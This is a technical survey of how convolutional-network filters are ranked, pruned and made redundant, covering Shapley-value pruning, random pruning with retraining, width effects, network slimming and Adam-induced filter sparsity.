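Dropout can weaken interactions between filters in the class score, as in AlexNet, and still create duplicate filters that protect accuracy, because the strength of an interaction depends on what f measures. The two duplicate filters in the earlier Shapley example have a strong interaction of −0.4. Now suppose each copy adds 1 to the score for the correct class, and the network answers correctly whenever the score is above 0.5. Their interaction measured by score is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, but removing one copy leaves the answer correct.

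When performance means accuracy, three networks with four filters each show that equal importance, weak interaction and duplication can occur separately. In each network, the filters together add 36 percentage points of accuracy:

- Equal importance: all four filters are needed, and without any one of them the network loses all 36 points. The filters have equal Shapley values but interact strongly, and none is a copy of another.
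- Weak interaction: one filter adds 33 points and the others add 1 point each, whichever filters are active. The filters don't interact, but their importance is very unequal.
- Duplication: two copies provide 30 points as long as either is active, and two copies of a different filter provide 6 points in the same way. Importance is unequal, and the copies interact strongly.

The table shows how many points each network loses. Targeted removal takes out the most damaging set of the given size.

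| Network | Shapley values | 1 removed at random | 1 targeted | 2 removed at random | 2 targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal importance | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Weak interaction | 33, 1, 1, 1 | 9 | 33 | 18 | 34 |
| Duplication | 15, 15, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 30 |

Duplication among filters best predicts whether a network survives random removal, but it protects against targeted removal only while fewer filters are removed than there are copies. Redundancy without near-copies gives similar protection if the remaining filters can supply the missing information.

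Filters that are equally important and interact weakly protect a network against targeted removal, because removing any 1% of them lowers performance by about 1%. Neither property is enough alone, as the table shows.

The SqueezeNet trained with dropout tolerated the loss of almost half its filters but not the loss of its top 30, so it resembles the network with duplication more than one whose filters contribute equally and independently. If the top 30 contributed independently, their Shapley values would have to average nearly 1.2 points, about 100 times the average filter's value, to account for the whole 35-point total. Otherwise, strong interactions must have made removing them together worse than their separate values suggest. Measuring the interactions among those 30 filters, with accuracy as the performance measure, would distinguish between these explanations.

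## Removing the least important filters

The SqueezeNet trained with filter dropout still worked after almost half its filters were removed, starting with the least valuable. Pruning relies on this spare capacity, and most pruning methods use an importance score to find it. Several of the usual scores do little better than random choice, and retraining removes much of the remaining difference. Choosing filters by Shapley value does less damage, but it helps most when there is too little data to retrain the network.

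### Four common scores

Many comparisons include the same four scores. In the formulas below, K_j,i is filter j's kernel for input grid i, y_j(p) is the filter's output at position p, M is the number of positions in its map, and L is the network's loss on one image.

- The L1 norm is the sum of the filter's absolute weights, Σ_i Σ_q |K_j,i(q)|. The argument for it is that small weights tend to produce small outputs.
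- The share of non-zero activations is the fraction of positions and images where y_j(p) is above zero. Papers usually state the opposite quantity, the average percentage of zeros (APoZ).
- Sensitivity is the average over images of Σ_p |∂L/∂y_j(p)|. It measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the filter's output.
- The Taylor score is the average over images of |(1/M) Σ_p (∂L/∂y_j(p)) · y_j(p)|, which multiplies each gradient by the output itself.

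The L1 norm needs no images and almost no computation, but it doesn't account for anything that happens after the convolution. If batch normalisation follows, doubling a filter's weights doubles the norm without changing what the next layer receives, because the normalisation divides by a standard deviation that has also doubled. Ranking filters by their share of non-zero activations favours those that respond to almost everything. A filter that responds only to waterfalls would have a low share, yet Zhou and colleagues found that removing one such filter lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Sensitivity can rank a useless filter highly, because a filter whose output is always zero can still have a large gradient.

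The Taylor score estimates the leave-one-out damage for every filter from one forward and one backward pass. Setting a map to zero changes each of its values by −y_j(p). If the loss were linear in these values, it would change by −Σ_p (∂L/∂y_j(p)) · y_j(p), which is the quantity inside the Taylor score apart from the sign and the division by M.

A straight-line estimate of the change in loss is unreliable when removing a filter changes the output a lot. Suppose a network outputs one number, the loss is the squared error, and the output is 0.1 too high. If a filter contributes 3 to that output, removing it makes the output 2.9 too low, and the loss rises from 0.01 to 8.41. The straight-line estimate multiplies the slope of the loss, 0.2, by the change in output, −3, and so gives a fall of 0.6.

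### A network with one useless unit

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, tested these scores on a network small enough to work out by hand. It has four ReLU units, A to D, and returns the larger of two non-negative inputs:

max(x₁, x₂) = ½ max(0, x₂ − x₁) + ½ max(0, x₁ − x₂) + ½ max(0, x₁ + x₂) + 0 · D.

The first three terms come from A, B and C. For inputs of 3 and 8, A contributes 2.5, B contributes nothing and C contributes 5.5, for a total of 8. Unit D has an outgoing weight of zero, so it never affects the output.

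Ancona and colleagues say a good score should be zero for D, equal for A and B, and above zero for A, B and C. It should also be higher for C than for A or B, because the network still gives the right answer for half of all inputs when it loses A or B.

The table shows the scores when each input is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10 and the loss is the squared error. The incoming weights are −1 and 1 for A, 2 and −2 for B, and 1 and 1 for both C and D. Doubling B's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight to ¼ leaves its contribution unchanged.

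| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of non-zero activations | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 2.08 | 2.08 | 29.17 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 6.25 | 6.25 | 37.5 | 0 |

The L1 norm and the share of non-zero activations both give the useless unit D as high a score as C, because neither measure depends on the outgoing weights. The L1 norm also gives A and B different scores, although they are equally useful. Sensitivity and the Taylor score are zero for every unit, even C, whose removal would cause large errors. This is because the intact network makes no errors, so the squared-error loss is at its minimum and all its gradients are zero.

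The Shapley values are computed from the loss when units are removed, which is the mean square of the removed units' combined contribution. Removing A alone raises the loss by 2.08, and removing C alone raises it by 29.17. Removing both raises it by 39.58, which is 8.33 more than the sum of the two. The Shapley value assigns half of this extra loss to each unit. Removing B and C together adds the same extra loss, which is also split equally. A and B are never active together, so removing both adds no extra loss. Unit A therefore gets 2.08 + 4.17 = 6.25, and C gets 29.17 + 4.17 + 4.17 = 37.5. The four values sum to 50, the loss when all the units are removed.

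Ancona and colleagues conclude that only the Shapley value meets all four requirements, but they compared it with only the four common scores. The leave-one-out score also meets them, although its values sum to 33.3 instead of 50. The example is therefore good evidence against the common scores, but showing that the Shapley value is better than leave-one-out requires a case with duplicate units. The example also makes gradients look worse than they are, because the usual classification loss never reaches exactly zero. Gradients do become very small on images that a network classifies with near certainty, and this is a reason to compute gradient-based scores on images the network did not train on.

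### Pruning without retraining

For real networks, Ancona and colleagues estimated Shapley values one layer at a time, using the loss as the performance measure. With five random orders and 100 images, estimating the values for one layer of VGG-16 took 4 to 22 seconds on one graphics processor. Ghorbani and Zou had needed 2,100 machine-hours for Inception-v3, but they ranked filters from all layers together and wanted precise estimates. Working within one layer also saves computation because each test reruns the network only from that layer onwards.

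In the first experiment, they removed filters from a VGG-16 with 93.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They pruned each layer separately, starting with its lowest-ranked filters, and did not retrain the network. The table gives the rise in test loss averaged over all removals in all layers, so lower is better. It also includes results from the same test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

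| Ranking | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-zero activations | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Random | 0.29 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.01 |
| Sensitivity | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Taylor | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| L1 norm | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Shapley value | 0.11 | 0.31 ± 0.01 |

On CIFAR-10, three of the common scores did about as well as random removal, with differences inside its margin of error, and the share of non-zero activations did worse than random. The Shapley ranking reduced the damage by about a third. On Fashion-MNIST, most of the common scores helped, but the Shapley ranking did much less damage than any of them.

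The CIFAR-10 result for the L1 norm seems to conflict with that of Li and colleagues, who found that removing the smallest filters of VGG-16 did less harm than random removal in most layers. However, Li and colleagues plotted accuracy, while the average in the table includes the rise in loss after nearly every filter in a layer has been removed. The loss is usually highest at that point, so it strongly affects the average, although anyone pruning a network would stop much earlier.

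In the second experiment, which was closer to real pruning, Ancona and colleagues removed filters from one layer after another, letting the damage accumulate, and again did not retrain. They used the CIFAR-10 network and a VGG-16 trained to distinguish 200 bird species. They removed 25% or 50% of the units in each pruned layer of the CIFAR-10 network, and 20% or 40% in the VGG-16. They left the first four convolutional layers intact because these have few filters, so pruning them saves little computation and reduces accuracy a lot.

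In results averaged over three runs, the Shapley ranking preserved the most accuracy in all four tests. Random removal came second at the lower removal rate on CIFAR-10, ahead of all the common scores, but did poorly on the birds. The Taylor score came second on the birds and was only average on CIFAR-10.

Each ranking in this experiment used 100 labelled images. At least half of the 200 bird species had no image among them, so a filter that matters only for a missing species could easily have received a low score. The Shapley ranking's success despite this suggests that much of what it measures is useful to many classes, but only a class-by-class test would show which species lost accuracy.

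### Filters that do harm

Unlike the Shapley value, the four common scores are never negative, so they cannot distinguish a harmful filter from a useful one of the same strength.

Ancona and colleagues used Shapley values to find harmful units in untrained networks with random weights and two fully connected hidden layers of 2,048 units each. They calculated every unit's Shapley value on 10,000 labelled images and deleted all the units with negative values. Accuracy started at about 10%, which is chance level. Among five random initialisations, the best pruned networks reached 50.0% on MNIST and 23.3% on CIFAR-10, without any change to the remaining weights.

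Choosing which units to delete was itself a way of fitting the networks to the labels, and random weights probably include many harmful units, so the result doesn't show how common harmful filters are after training. Ghorbani and Zou provide better evidence that such filters exist. They repaired a trained face classifier by removing filters, but those filters were harmful on a different collection of faces from the one used in training.

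Ancona and colleagues found that the same unit in a trained network could help greatly on some images and do great harm on others. Its mean value might then be close to zero or negative, so ranking units by the mean alone would remove it early, even though many images depend on it. To avoid this, they ranked each unit by the mean of its values over the images plus twice their standard deviation. A unit with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.9 and outranks one with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which scores 0.5. Only a unit that does harm fairly consistently gets a negative score.

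Ancona and colleagues used this adjusted score in both pruning experiments on trained networks, but not in those on untrained networks. The adjusted score no longer divides the total loss among the units, so the axioms behind the Shapley value do not fully apply to it. The adjustment may also explain part of the score's advantage over the common scores.

### Random pruning followed by retraining

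Retraining after pruning can make the choice of filters much less important. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) argued in *Recovering from Random Pruning* that pruned networks recover because the remaining filters adapt, not because the scoring method picked out the right filters to remove.

They started with a VGG-16 that classified about 69% of ImageNet test images correctly. Working backwards from the later layers, they removed the same share of filters from each layer and retrained the network for one epoch after each step. They then retrained it for 12 more epochs on a tenth of the training images. For 50% removal, they also repeated the final stage with all 1.3 million training images.

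Besides three of the common scores, they tested a filter's mean activation, its entropy (how much its average output varies from image to image), and its scaled entropy, which is the mean activation multiplied by the entropy.

| Ranking | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | 50% removed, all training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% | 67.6% |
| Mean activation | 65.2% | 57.0% | 40.9% | 66.6% |
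| Random | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% | 67.0% |
| Share of non-zero activations | 64.7% | 56.4% | 42.2% | 67.1% |
| Entropy | 64.1% | 54.9% | 40.5% | 66.4% |
| Scaled entropy | 63.7% | 55.0% | 40.1% | 66.3% |
| Sensitivity | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% | 66.6% |

Only the L1 norm beat random pruning at all three removal rates. With half the filters removed, it led random pruning by 2.4 points after retraining on a tenth of the images and by 0.6 points after retraining on all of them. The gap between the best and worst rankings also shrank, from 5.0 points to 1.3.

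In ResNet-50, random pruning beat the L1 norm by 0.4 to 0.8 points in all six comparisons. The tables give one result for each method, without error bars, so differences this small could be due to chance. The broader finding is more secure, because random pruning performed comparably in two architectures and at several removal rates.

Mittal and colleagues also tried to adapt VGG-16 to only 52 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. One of their scores was a version of sensitivity calculated only on images of those classes, which should have favoured the filters that the smaller task needed. After retraining on the 52 classes, networks pruned with this score did worse than randomly pruned ones at every removal rate. With half the filters removed, accuracy was 79.5% with this score, 82.0% with random pruning and 82.3% with the L1 norm. Bau and colleagues had more success finding filters important to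 particular classes, but they measured the damage from removing each filter instead of relying on gradients.

### What retraining changes

Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning*, a longer version of the same study, looked at which parts of the network have to adapt. They pruned VGG-16 and allowed only some of the layers to change during retraining:

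| Layers retrained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 67% |
| Convolutional layers only | 66.2% |
| The pruned layer and its immediate neighbours | 57.9% |
| Fully connected layers only | 8% |

The recovery therefore comes almost entirely from changes to the remaining filters, spread over many layers. An importance score measures each filter's importance before those changes. If retraining lets the remaining filters replace a removed filter's function, its earlier importance has little effect on the final accuracy. Retraining also changed the L1 norms. After Mittal and colleagues kept the half of a layer's filters with the largest norms, the distribution of norms moved back towards a bell curve, similar to the one they saw after random pruning.

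The surviving filters still seem to be a useful starting point. When Mittal and colleagues trained a VGG-16 from scratch with half as many filters in every convolutional layer, it reached 61.9%, compared with about 67% for a pruned network. The pruned network may have been larger, which could favour it, because another passage in the paper describes removing filters from only the first 11 of the 13 convolutional layers.

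The amount of retraining explains much of the difference between the two research groups' results. Ancona and colleagues did no retraining in their main experiments, and the ranking mattered a great deal. With retraining on even a tenth of ImageNet, about 130,000 images, most rankings ended within a few points of random pruning. Ancona and colleagues also found that the differences between rankings in their own networks shrank as they added fine-tuning data.

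Retraining cannot fully explain why random pruning does as well as most other methods. Mittal and colleagues also measured accuracy immediately after pruning each layer, before the network could recover from that step. Random pruning did no more harm than the other methods, except in the first four layers, where the L1 norm did less damage. In the CIFAR-10 test, the common scores were also no better than random removal, even without retraining.

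The Shapley ranking was the exception in that test, but Mittal and colleagues did not test it. It could be worth the extra computation when someone has only a few hundred images or cannot retrain at all. With a full training set, longer retraining may be a better use of that computation.

Some of a network's filters may still be more important than others. Randomly pruning half of a layer's filters leaves about half of the most important ones in place, and retraining starts from those. Removing the highest-ranked filters first and then retraining would be a harder test of the claim that it doesn't matter which filters are removed.

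### Agreement between two rankings

Accuracy after retraining is a poor measure of a ranking's quality, so another way to check a ranking is to see whether a different method produces the same order. *Neuron ranking* (Adamczewski and Park, 2019) compared Shapley values with a method it called importance switches. It used small networks with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST.

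The Shapley values came from deleting sets of units and measuring accuracy on validation images. The second method multiplied each unit's output, before the ReLU, by an adjustable number called a switch. The switches in a layer had to sum to 1, so one could increase only if others decreased. The original weights stayed frozen while the switches were trained to make the network's answers as good as possible. The training used variational inference, which fits a probability distribution over the switches, and the units were ranked by the average value of their switches.

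The table shows how many units the two methods both placed at the top, with the number expected if the rankings were unrelated.

| Layer | Units in layer | Top units compared | Shared, MNIST | Shared, Fashion-MNIST | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 10 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Second convolutional | 20 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1.25 |
| First fully connected | 100 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
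| Second fully connected | 25 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Adamczewski and Park call the two rankings very similar, but this is true only of some layers. In the last layer of the Fashion-MNIST network, the two methods share all five top units, which would happen by chance about once in 53,000 comparisons. In the first convolutional layer, they share three of the top five, which is close to what chance would produce. Across all eight comparisons, they share 28 top units, while chance would give about 11 or 12.

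The two lists overlap enough to suggest that some units matter more than others whichever method ranks them, but not enough to treat either list as the correct order. Adamczewski and Park suggest that errors in the Shapley estimates may explain some of the disagreement in larger layers. They could test every set of units only in layers with up to 25 units, so they had to rely on sampling for the layer with 100. The lists also differ in places for the smaller layers, so sampling cannot explain all of the disagreement.

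### Criteria in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to propose new scores, but Ghimire, Lee and Kim (2025) note in *Loss-Aware Automatic Selection of Structured Pruning Criteria for Deep Neural Network Acceleration* that there is no widely accepted rule for choosing between them. Their method uses four scores, two that measure weight size and two that measure similarity to other filters. At each step, it ranks every layer's filters by each score, tries removing the lowest-ranked filters under each one, and keeps the option with the lowest loss on a small sample of training images.

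The best way to score filters can depend on the network. In *Bonsai*, Bingham and Helmich (2026) compared four statistics of a filter's weights: standard deviation, range, mean absolute value and maximum absolute value. They plotted accuracy before retraining against the share of the network removed, and calculated the area under each curve. On one MNIST network, the standard deviation gave an area of 0.824 and the maximum absolute value gave 0.224. The effects of the four statistics differed between networks, so they recommend plotting these curves for each new network before choosing a statistic.

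After retraining, the differences are usually much smaller. Sadaqa and Liu (2025), in *Compressing CNN models for resource-constrained systems by channel and layer pruning*, tested four scores on a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100. They used each score first to remove filters and then to remove a whole block of two layers, and fine-tuned the result. The scores were weight size, a Taylor score, the learned scale in each filter's batch normalisation, and the rank of the filter's feature map, which is roughly the number of independent patterns among the map's rows.

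| Score | Accuracy | Weights and other parameters | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 71.3% | 859,000 | 127.6 million |
| Feature-map rank | 70.7% | 604,000 | 91.9 million |
| Batch-normalisation scale | 69.9% | 744,000 | 76.0 million |
| Taylor | 69.6% | 800,000 | 93.6 million |
| Weight size | 69.5% | 804,000 | 93.7 million |

Feature-map rank gave the highest accuracy and the fewest parameters. The batch-normalisation score removed the most computation, so its lower accuracy does not show that it is a worse method. To rank the scores fairly, one would need to compare networks with the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation. These two measures do not always predict running time. On a small computer designed for devices such as drones, the network pruned by weight size had the greatest reduction in running time.

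In a more controlled comparison, Rokh, Azarpeyvand and colleagues (2026), in *SPRUNN*, used four scores to choose which half of the filters to remove from ResNet-20 and ResNet-32, with the same retraining each time. Their own score, structural proximity, gave the highest accuracy in both networks. The other three were the size of a filter's weights, its distance from the centre of the layer's filters (the geometric median) and the angle between its weights and those of other filters.

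Structural proximity is a score for finding filters that others could replace. At each weight position, the layer's filters are sorted by their value, and the gaps between each filter and its neighbours on either side are measured. A filter's score is the sum of its gaps over all positions, and the filters with the lowest scores are removed first. Because the neighbours can be different filters at each position, a filter can have a low score without closely resembling any other filter.

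Rokh and colleagues also found that a pruned network's accuracy depends heavily on the learning rate used in retraining. A pruned ResNet-20 reached 91.5% on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.007, but only 85.6% with 0.1, the rate at which its original training began, and 86.7% with 0.00001. The results they list for five pruning methods on ResNet-20, including their own, range from 90.8% to 91.5%. A badly chosen learning rate can therefore lower accuracy by several times the difference between these methods, so comparisons between papers with different retraining schedules are unreliable.

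Bingham and Helmich, Sadaqa and Liu, and Rokh and colleagues all compare scores with one another, but not with random removal. Their results can show that one score beats another on a particular network, but not whether either beats random removal, which is the question Mittal and colleagues raised in 2018. Testing this would require several random selections of filters for each network, with the same number removed from each layer and the same retraining as for the scores.

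## Weight decay, sparsity penalties, initialisation and width

Width affects how many filters a network can spare more than dropout does, and more consistently. As networks get wider, the number of spare units usually grows faster than the network, with or without dropout and weight decay. Some penalties switch off most of a network's filters during training. Removing those filters does not reduce accuracy, but the network's accuracy then depends entirely on the few that remain.

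### Prunable and redundant units

In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) asked why widening a network rarely makes it less accurate on new images, even when it has far more weights than training examples. They trained ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, and AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, at widths from a quarter to four times normal. The widest versions of Inception-v3 were too large for their hardware, so they widened a single layer instead. The convolutional layers of their small AlexNet have 96 and 256 filters at normal width, and 384 and 1,024 at four times that width.

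They counted two kinds of spare unit:

- Prunable units can go without much change in the network's answers. Casper and colleagues removed units at random and estimated what share could go before 20% of the answers on test images changed.
- Redundant units have outputs that are weighted sums of other outputs in the same layer. Casper and colleagues counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in a layer's outputs, and treated the remainder as redundant. If 256 filters need 60 components, 196 are redundant.

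Counting changed answers is stricter than measuring accuracy, because a damaged network can keep the same accuracy while getting different images right.

In convolutional layers, a unit is a whole feature map when measuring redundancy but a single position in a map when measuring prunability. Removing half the units at random in the prunability test therefore leaves about half of every map intact. AlexNet also has pooling steps that keep only the largest value in each 3 × 3 window. If the ablation comes before the pooling, removing half the positions empties only about one window in 512. The prunability results are therefore closer to a test of ordinary dropout than of filter dropout, and they probably overstate how many whole filters a network could lose.

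### Copies that cannot replace each other

Casper and colleagues proved that units can be prunable without being redundant, and vice versa, by constructing wide networks that compute exactly the same function as a narrow one. The table shows their constructions for a narrow network whose single unit outputs 1 and has an outgoing weight of 2. Each wide network adds a second unit.

| Second unit | Outgoing weights | Intact output | Without unit 1 | Without unit 2 | Spare units |
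|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first | 2 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Prunable and redundant |
| Unrelated to the first | 2 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Prunable only |
| Copy of the first | 51 and −49 | 2 | −49 | 51 | Redundant only |

The two units in the last network are identical, but removing either one ruins the output because their large contributions no longer cancel. An engineer could delete the second unit without changing the output by also changing the first one's weight from 51 to 2. Ablation doesn't adjust the remaining weights, so a network with many redundant units may still be fragile.

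Weight decay discourages this kind of cancellation, but it does not favour sharing work between copies. Suppose a ReLU unit has incoming weights of length a and outgoing weights of length o. The size of its contribution is proportional to c = ao, while the L2 penalty is a² + o². For a given c, the penalty is lowest when a = o, where it equals 2c. The total penalty therefore depends on the sum of the contributions' sizes, whereas the dropout penalty depends on the sum of their squares:

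| Contributions of two copies | Lowest L2 penalty | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 51 and −49 | 200 | 5,002 |

Weight decay penalises one strong unit and two equal copies equally, while dropout favours the copies. This comparison does not hold with batch normalisation, which cancels any change in the length of the incoming weight vector.

### Effects of width and regularisers

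Casper and colleagues summarised their results as a gain, the average factor by which the number of prunable or redundant units grows when the width doubles. They expect untrained networks to have a gain of 2, which means that the share of these units stays constant. With a gain of 2.5, the four doublings from a quarter to four times normal width would multiply the number of these units by 39 and the total number of units by 16, so their share would rise by a factor of 2.4.

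Casper and colleagues compared AlexNets trained on CIFAR-10 with no explicit regulariser, with data augmentation (random changes to the training images), with dropout, with weight decay and with all three. The gain was above 2 for both kinds of unit in every case, and they describe the regularisers' effects as modest. Across all their main experiments, the gain was above 2 except for redundancy in Inception-v3 and prunability in ResNet56 networks trained on random labels.

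This result is weak evidence about how much a regulariser protects a network at a fixed width, because the gain would be the same if dropout doubled the number of spare units at every width. The result also does not contradict the SqueezeNet experiment with filter dropout, because Casper and colleagues did not remove whole filters.

The redundancy in AlexNets trained without weight decay also seems to conflict with Doimo and colleagues' finding that only networks trained with weight decay were redundant, but the two studies used different tests. Doimo and colleagues tested whether small random subsets of units could reconstruct the last hidden layer. Casper and colleagues averaged over all layers and used the best possible components, which is an easier test to pass.

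Networks trained on random labels also developed more spare units as they grew wider, so having many spare units does not indicate that a network will generalise. The number of units that were not spare also increased with width, but it less than doubled each time the width doubled. When Casper and colleagues widened one layer of Inception-v3, the number of spare units rose only in that layer.

### Starting weights

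Initialisation had a clearer effect than the regularisers. Casper and colleagues compared three standard rules for drawing the starting weights. For a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, the weights have variance 2/n_in under the He rule, 1/n_in under the LeCun rule and 2/(n_in + n_out) under the Glorot rule. In AlexNet's connection from 384 units to 192, these variances are 0.0052, 0.0026 and 0.0035.

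Changes to the initialisation rule that gave AlexNets more prunable units also gave them fewer redundant ones. Drawing the initial weights from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one gave similar results, which suggests that the variance matters more than the shape of the distribution. In small MLPs with 10,000 inputs, the smallest initial weights produced the most redundancy. This agrees with the later finding by Xu and colleagues that filters cluster into a few directions when training starts from very small weights. In MLPs with only 10 inputs, the variance made little difference.

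Casper and colleagues trained AlexNet, ResNet18 and ResNet56 by gradient descent with momentum, and found that batch size and learning rate had no discernible effect on either kind of unit. Batch size matters much more with some other optimisers, which can switch filters off entirely.

### Penalising each filter's scale

Liu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*, switched filters off deliberately. After batch normalisation, a filter's output is γẑ + β, where ẑ is the standardised output, γ the learned scale and β the learned shift. Liu and colleagues added an L1 penalty on the scales:

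loss = classification loss + λ Σ |γ|.

If a filter hardly helps classification, little counteracts the penalty, and the filter's scale shrinks almost to zero. The filter's output is then nearly constant, so removing the filter changes little.

The penalty on a filter's scale, γ, needs batch normalisation to work well. Without it, training could shrink the scale and enlarge the filter's kernel weights to compensate. Even with batch normalisation, halving γ and the shift β while doubling the next layer's weights for that map lowers the penalty without changing the result, because a ReLU halves its output when its input halves. Liu and colleagues also used weight decay, which penalises the larger weights this compensation requires.

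In a VGGNet trained on CIFAR-10 without the penalty, the scales were widely spread. With the penalty at λ = 10⁻⁴, almost all were close to zero. After Liu and colleagues removed the 70% of filters with the smallest scales and fine-tuned the network, its test error was 6.20%, compared with 6.34% for a network trained normally. They could also remove filters from a DenseNet-40 (a 40-layer network in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier ones) trained with the penalty. Even without fine-tuning, its test error stayed below that of the normally trained network until the share of filters removed passed a threshold.

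Their ImageNet result is less informative about filters. They removed half the units of an 11-layer VGG with no loss of accuracy, but 5,094 of those units were in fully connected layers. Only 378 were convolutional filters, 14% of the filters in the network.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the procedure on the CIFAR-10 VGGNet, removing up to half of the remaining filters in each round:

| Round | Error before removal | Error after removal and fine-tuning |
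|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.38% | 6.51% |
| 2 | 6.23% | 6.11% |
| 3 | 5.87% | 6.10% |
| 4 | 6.19% | 6.59% |
| 5 | 5.96% | 7.73% |
| 6 | 7.79% | 9.70% |

At the start of round 5, the network had 1,034 of its original 5,504 filters left and was more accurate than the original network. But removing more filters from it raised the error by almost 2 points, even after fine-tuning.

Later versions changed how the penalty affects scales of different sizes. *Improving Network Slimming with Nonconvex Regularization* (2020) replaces the L1 penalty with functions that grow more slowly for large scales, so the scales of important filters shrink less. *A Proximal Algorithm for Network Slimming* (2023) uses soft thresholding, which subtracts a fixed amount from the size of every scale and sets any scale smaller than that amount to exactly zero.

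### Filters that Adam switches off

Filters can also become inactive without anyone intending it. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network with seven convolutional layers and 1,856 filters, using batch normalisation and ReLUs. They counted a filter as inactive if the absolute value of its batch normalisation scale was below 0.001. Setting the inactive filters to zero did not affect test error.

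| Training | Inactive, CIFAR-10 | Error, CIFAR-10 | Inactive, CIFAR-100 | Error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum, L2 penalty | 0% | 11.8% | 0% | 37.4% |
| Adam, no penalty | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 40.3% |
| Adam, separate weight decay | 40% | 11.2% | 3% | 36.2% |
| Adam, L2 penalty | 70% | 10.5% | 47% | 36.6% |

All the penalties in the table have a strength of 10⁻⁴. Adaptive optimisers adjust the step for each weight, and Adam does this by dividing by the recent size of that weight's gradients. An L2 penalty adds a term to the gradient before this division, while separate weight decay shrinks the weight afterwards.

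Mehta and colleagues attribute the inactive filters to two effects. The first is that Adam learned more selective filters in later layers. A ReLU passes a gradient back only where its input is positive, which for a positive scale means ẑ > −β/γ. In the sixth layer, Adam gave the filters positive scales and negative shifts, so they were active at most about half the time. Gradient descent gave some filters positive shifts. A filter that is rarely active seldom receives a gradient from the classification loss, but the penalty shrinks it at every step. ("Selective" here means rarely active, whatever the class.)

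Second, Adam magnifies an L2 penalty when the other gradients are small. Suppose a filter's scale is 1 and it no longer receives gradient from the classification loss. The penalty's gradient is 10⁻⁴, but Adam divides it by its own recent size, so each step is about as large as the learning rate, 0.001, and the scale reaches zero after roughly 1,000 steps. With separate weight decay, or with gradient descent and momentum at the study's settings, the scale would shrink by only about 10% in that time.

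Other experiments support this explanation. AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that never lets the divisor shrink, left 13% of the filters inactive on CIFAR-100 instead of 47%. Increasing the batch size from 20 to 160 images reduced the inactive share from 57% to 29%. A filter active on one image in 100 receives a gradient in about 18% of batches of 20 images and 80% of batches of 160.

Harder tasks and narrower networks left fewer filters inactive. On ImageNet the same design had almost none, and a VGG-16 had 292 out of 4,224. The published percentages also show how many filters stayed active in networks of different widths, all trained with Adam and an L2 penalty:

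| Filters in network | Active, CIFAR-10 | Active, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 370 | 480 |
| 960 | 470 | 864 |
| 1,856 | 557 | 1,002 |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of filters almost fourfold produced only 50% more active filters. This matches the pattern Casper and colleagues found, in which most of the added width becomes spare.

### Dependence on the surviving filters

Removing the lowest-ranked filters from such networks barely affects accuracy because those filters already do nothing. Mehta and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with a stronger L2 penalty, then deleted 76% of its filters, which contained 95% of the convolutional weights. Without retraining, test error rose only from 39.0% to 39.3%.

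The same accuracy must then come from fewer filters. The CIFAR-10 network with 10.5% error has 79.5 percentage points of accuracy above chance. Dividing this among all 1,856 filters gives an average Shapley value of 0.043 points. Inactive filters have values of about zero, so the average for the 557 active ones is 0.143 points, more than three times as high. A higher average does not prove that the most important filters matter more than those in a network with every filter active, since that network may also rely on only a few filters.

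Some layers, however, are more fragile because of the architecture. Mehta and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 that had 7.2% error, although 99% of the filters in each of its last two convolutional layers were inactive, leaving about five of 512 working. Holding the outputs of those five filters constant in either layer would make the network give nearly every image the same answer, as with SqueezeNet's narrowest layers. In an ordinary VGG-16, the smallest set of filters certain to have this effect is the entire first layer of 64.

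No published study appears to have tested the prediction directly by removing the highest-ranked filters first from matching convolutional networks with and without these penalties. The nearest test comes from Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, who trained fully connected networks to add numbers modulo 31. With Adam and an L2 penalty, about 84 of the 256 units in the first hidden layer ended up nearly unused. To measure how evenly the layer used its units, Sager and colleagues calculated an effective number from the lengths of their outgoing weights, a_j:

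effective number = (Σ a_j)² / Σ a_j².

This equals 256 if all the lengths are the same and 1 if only one is above zero. It was about 154 with ordinary training. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every unit, it rose to 254 and test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

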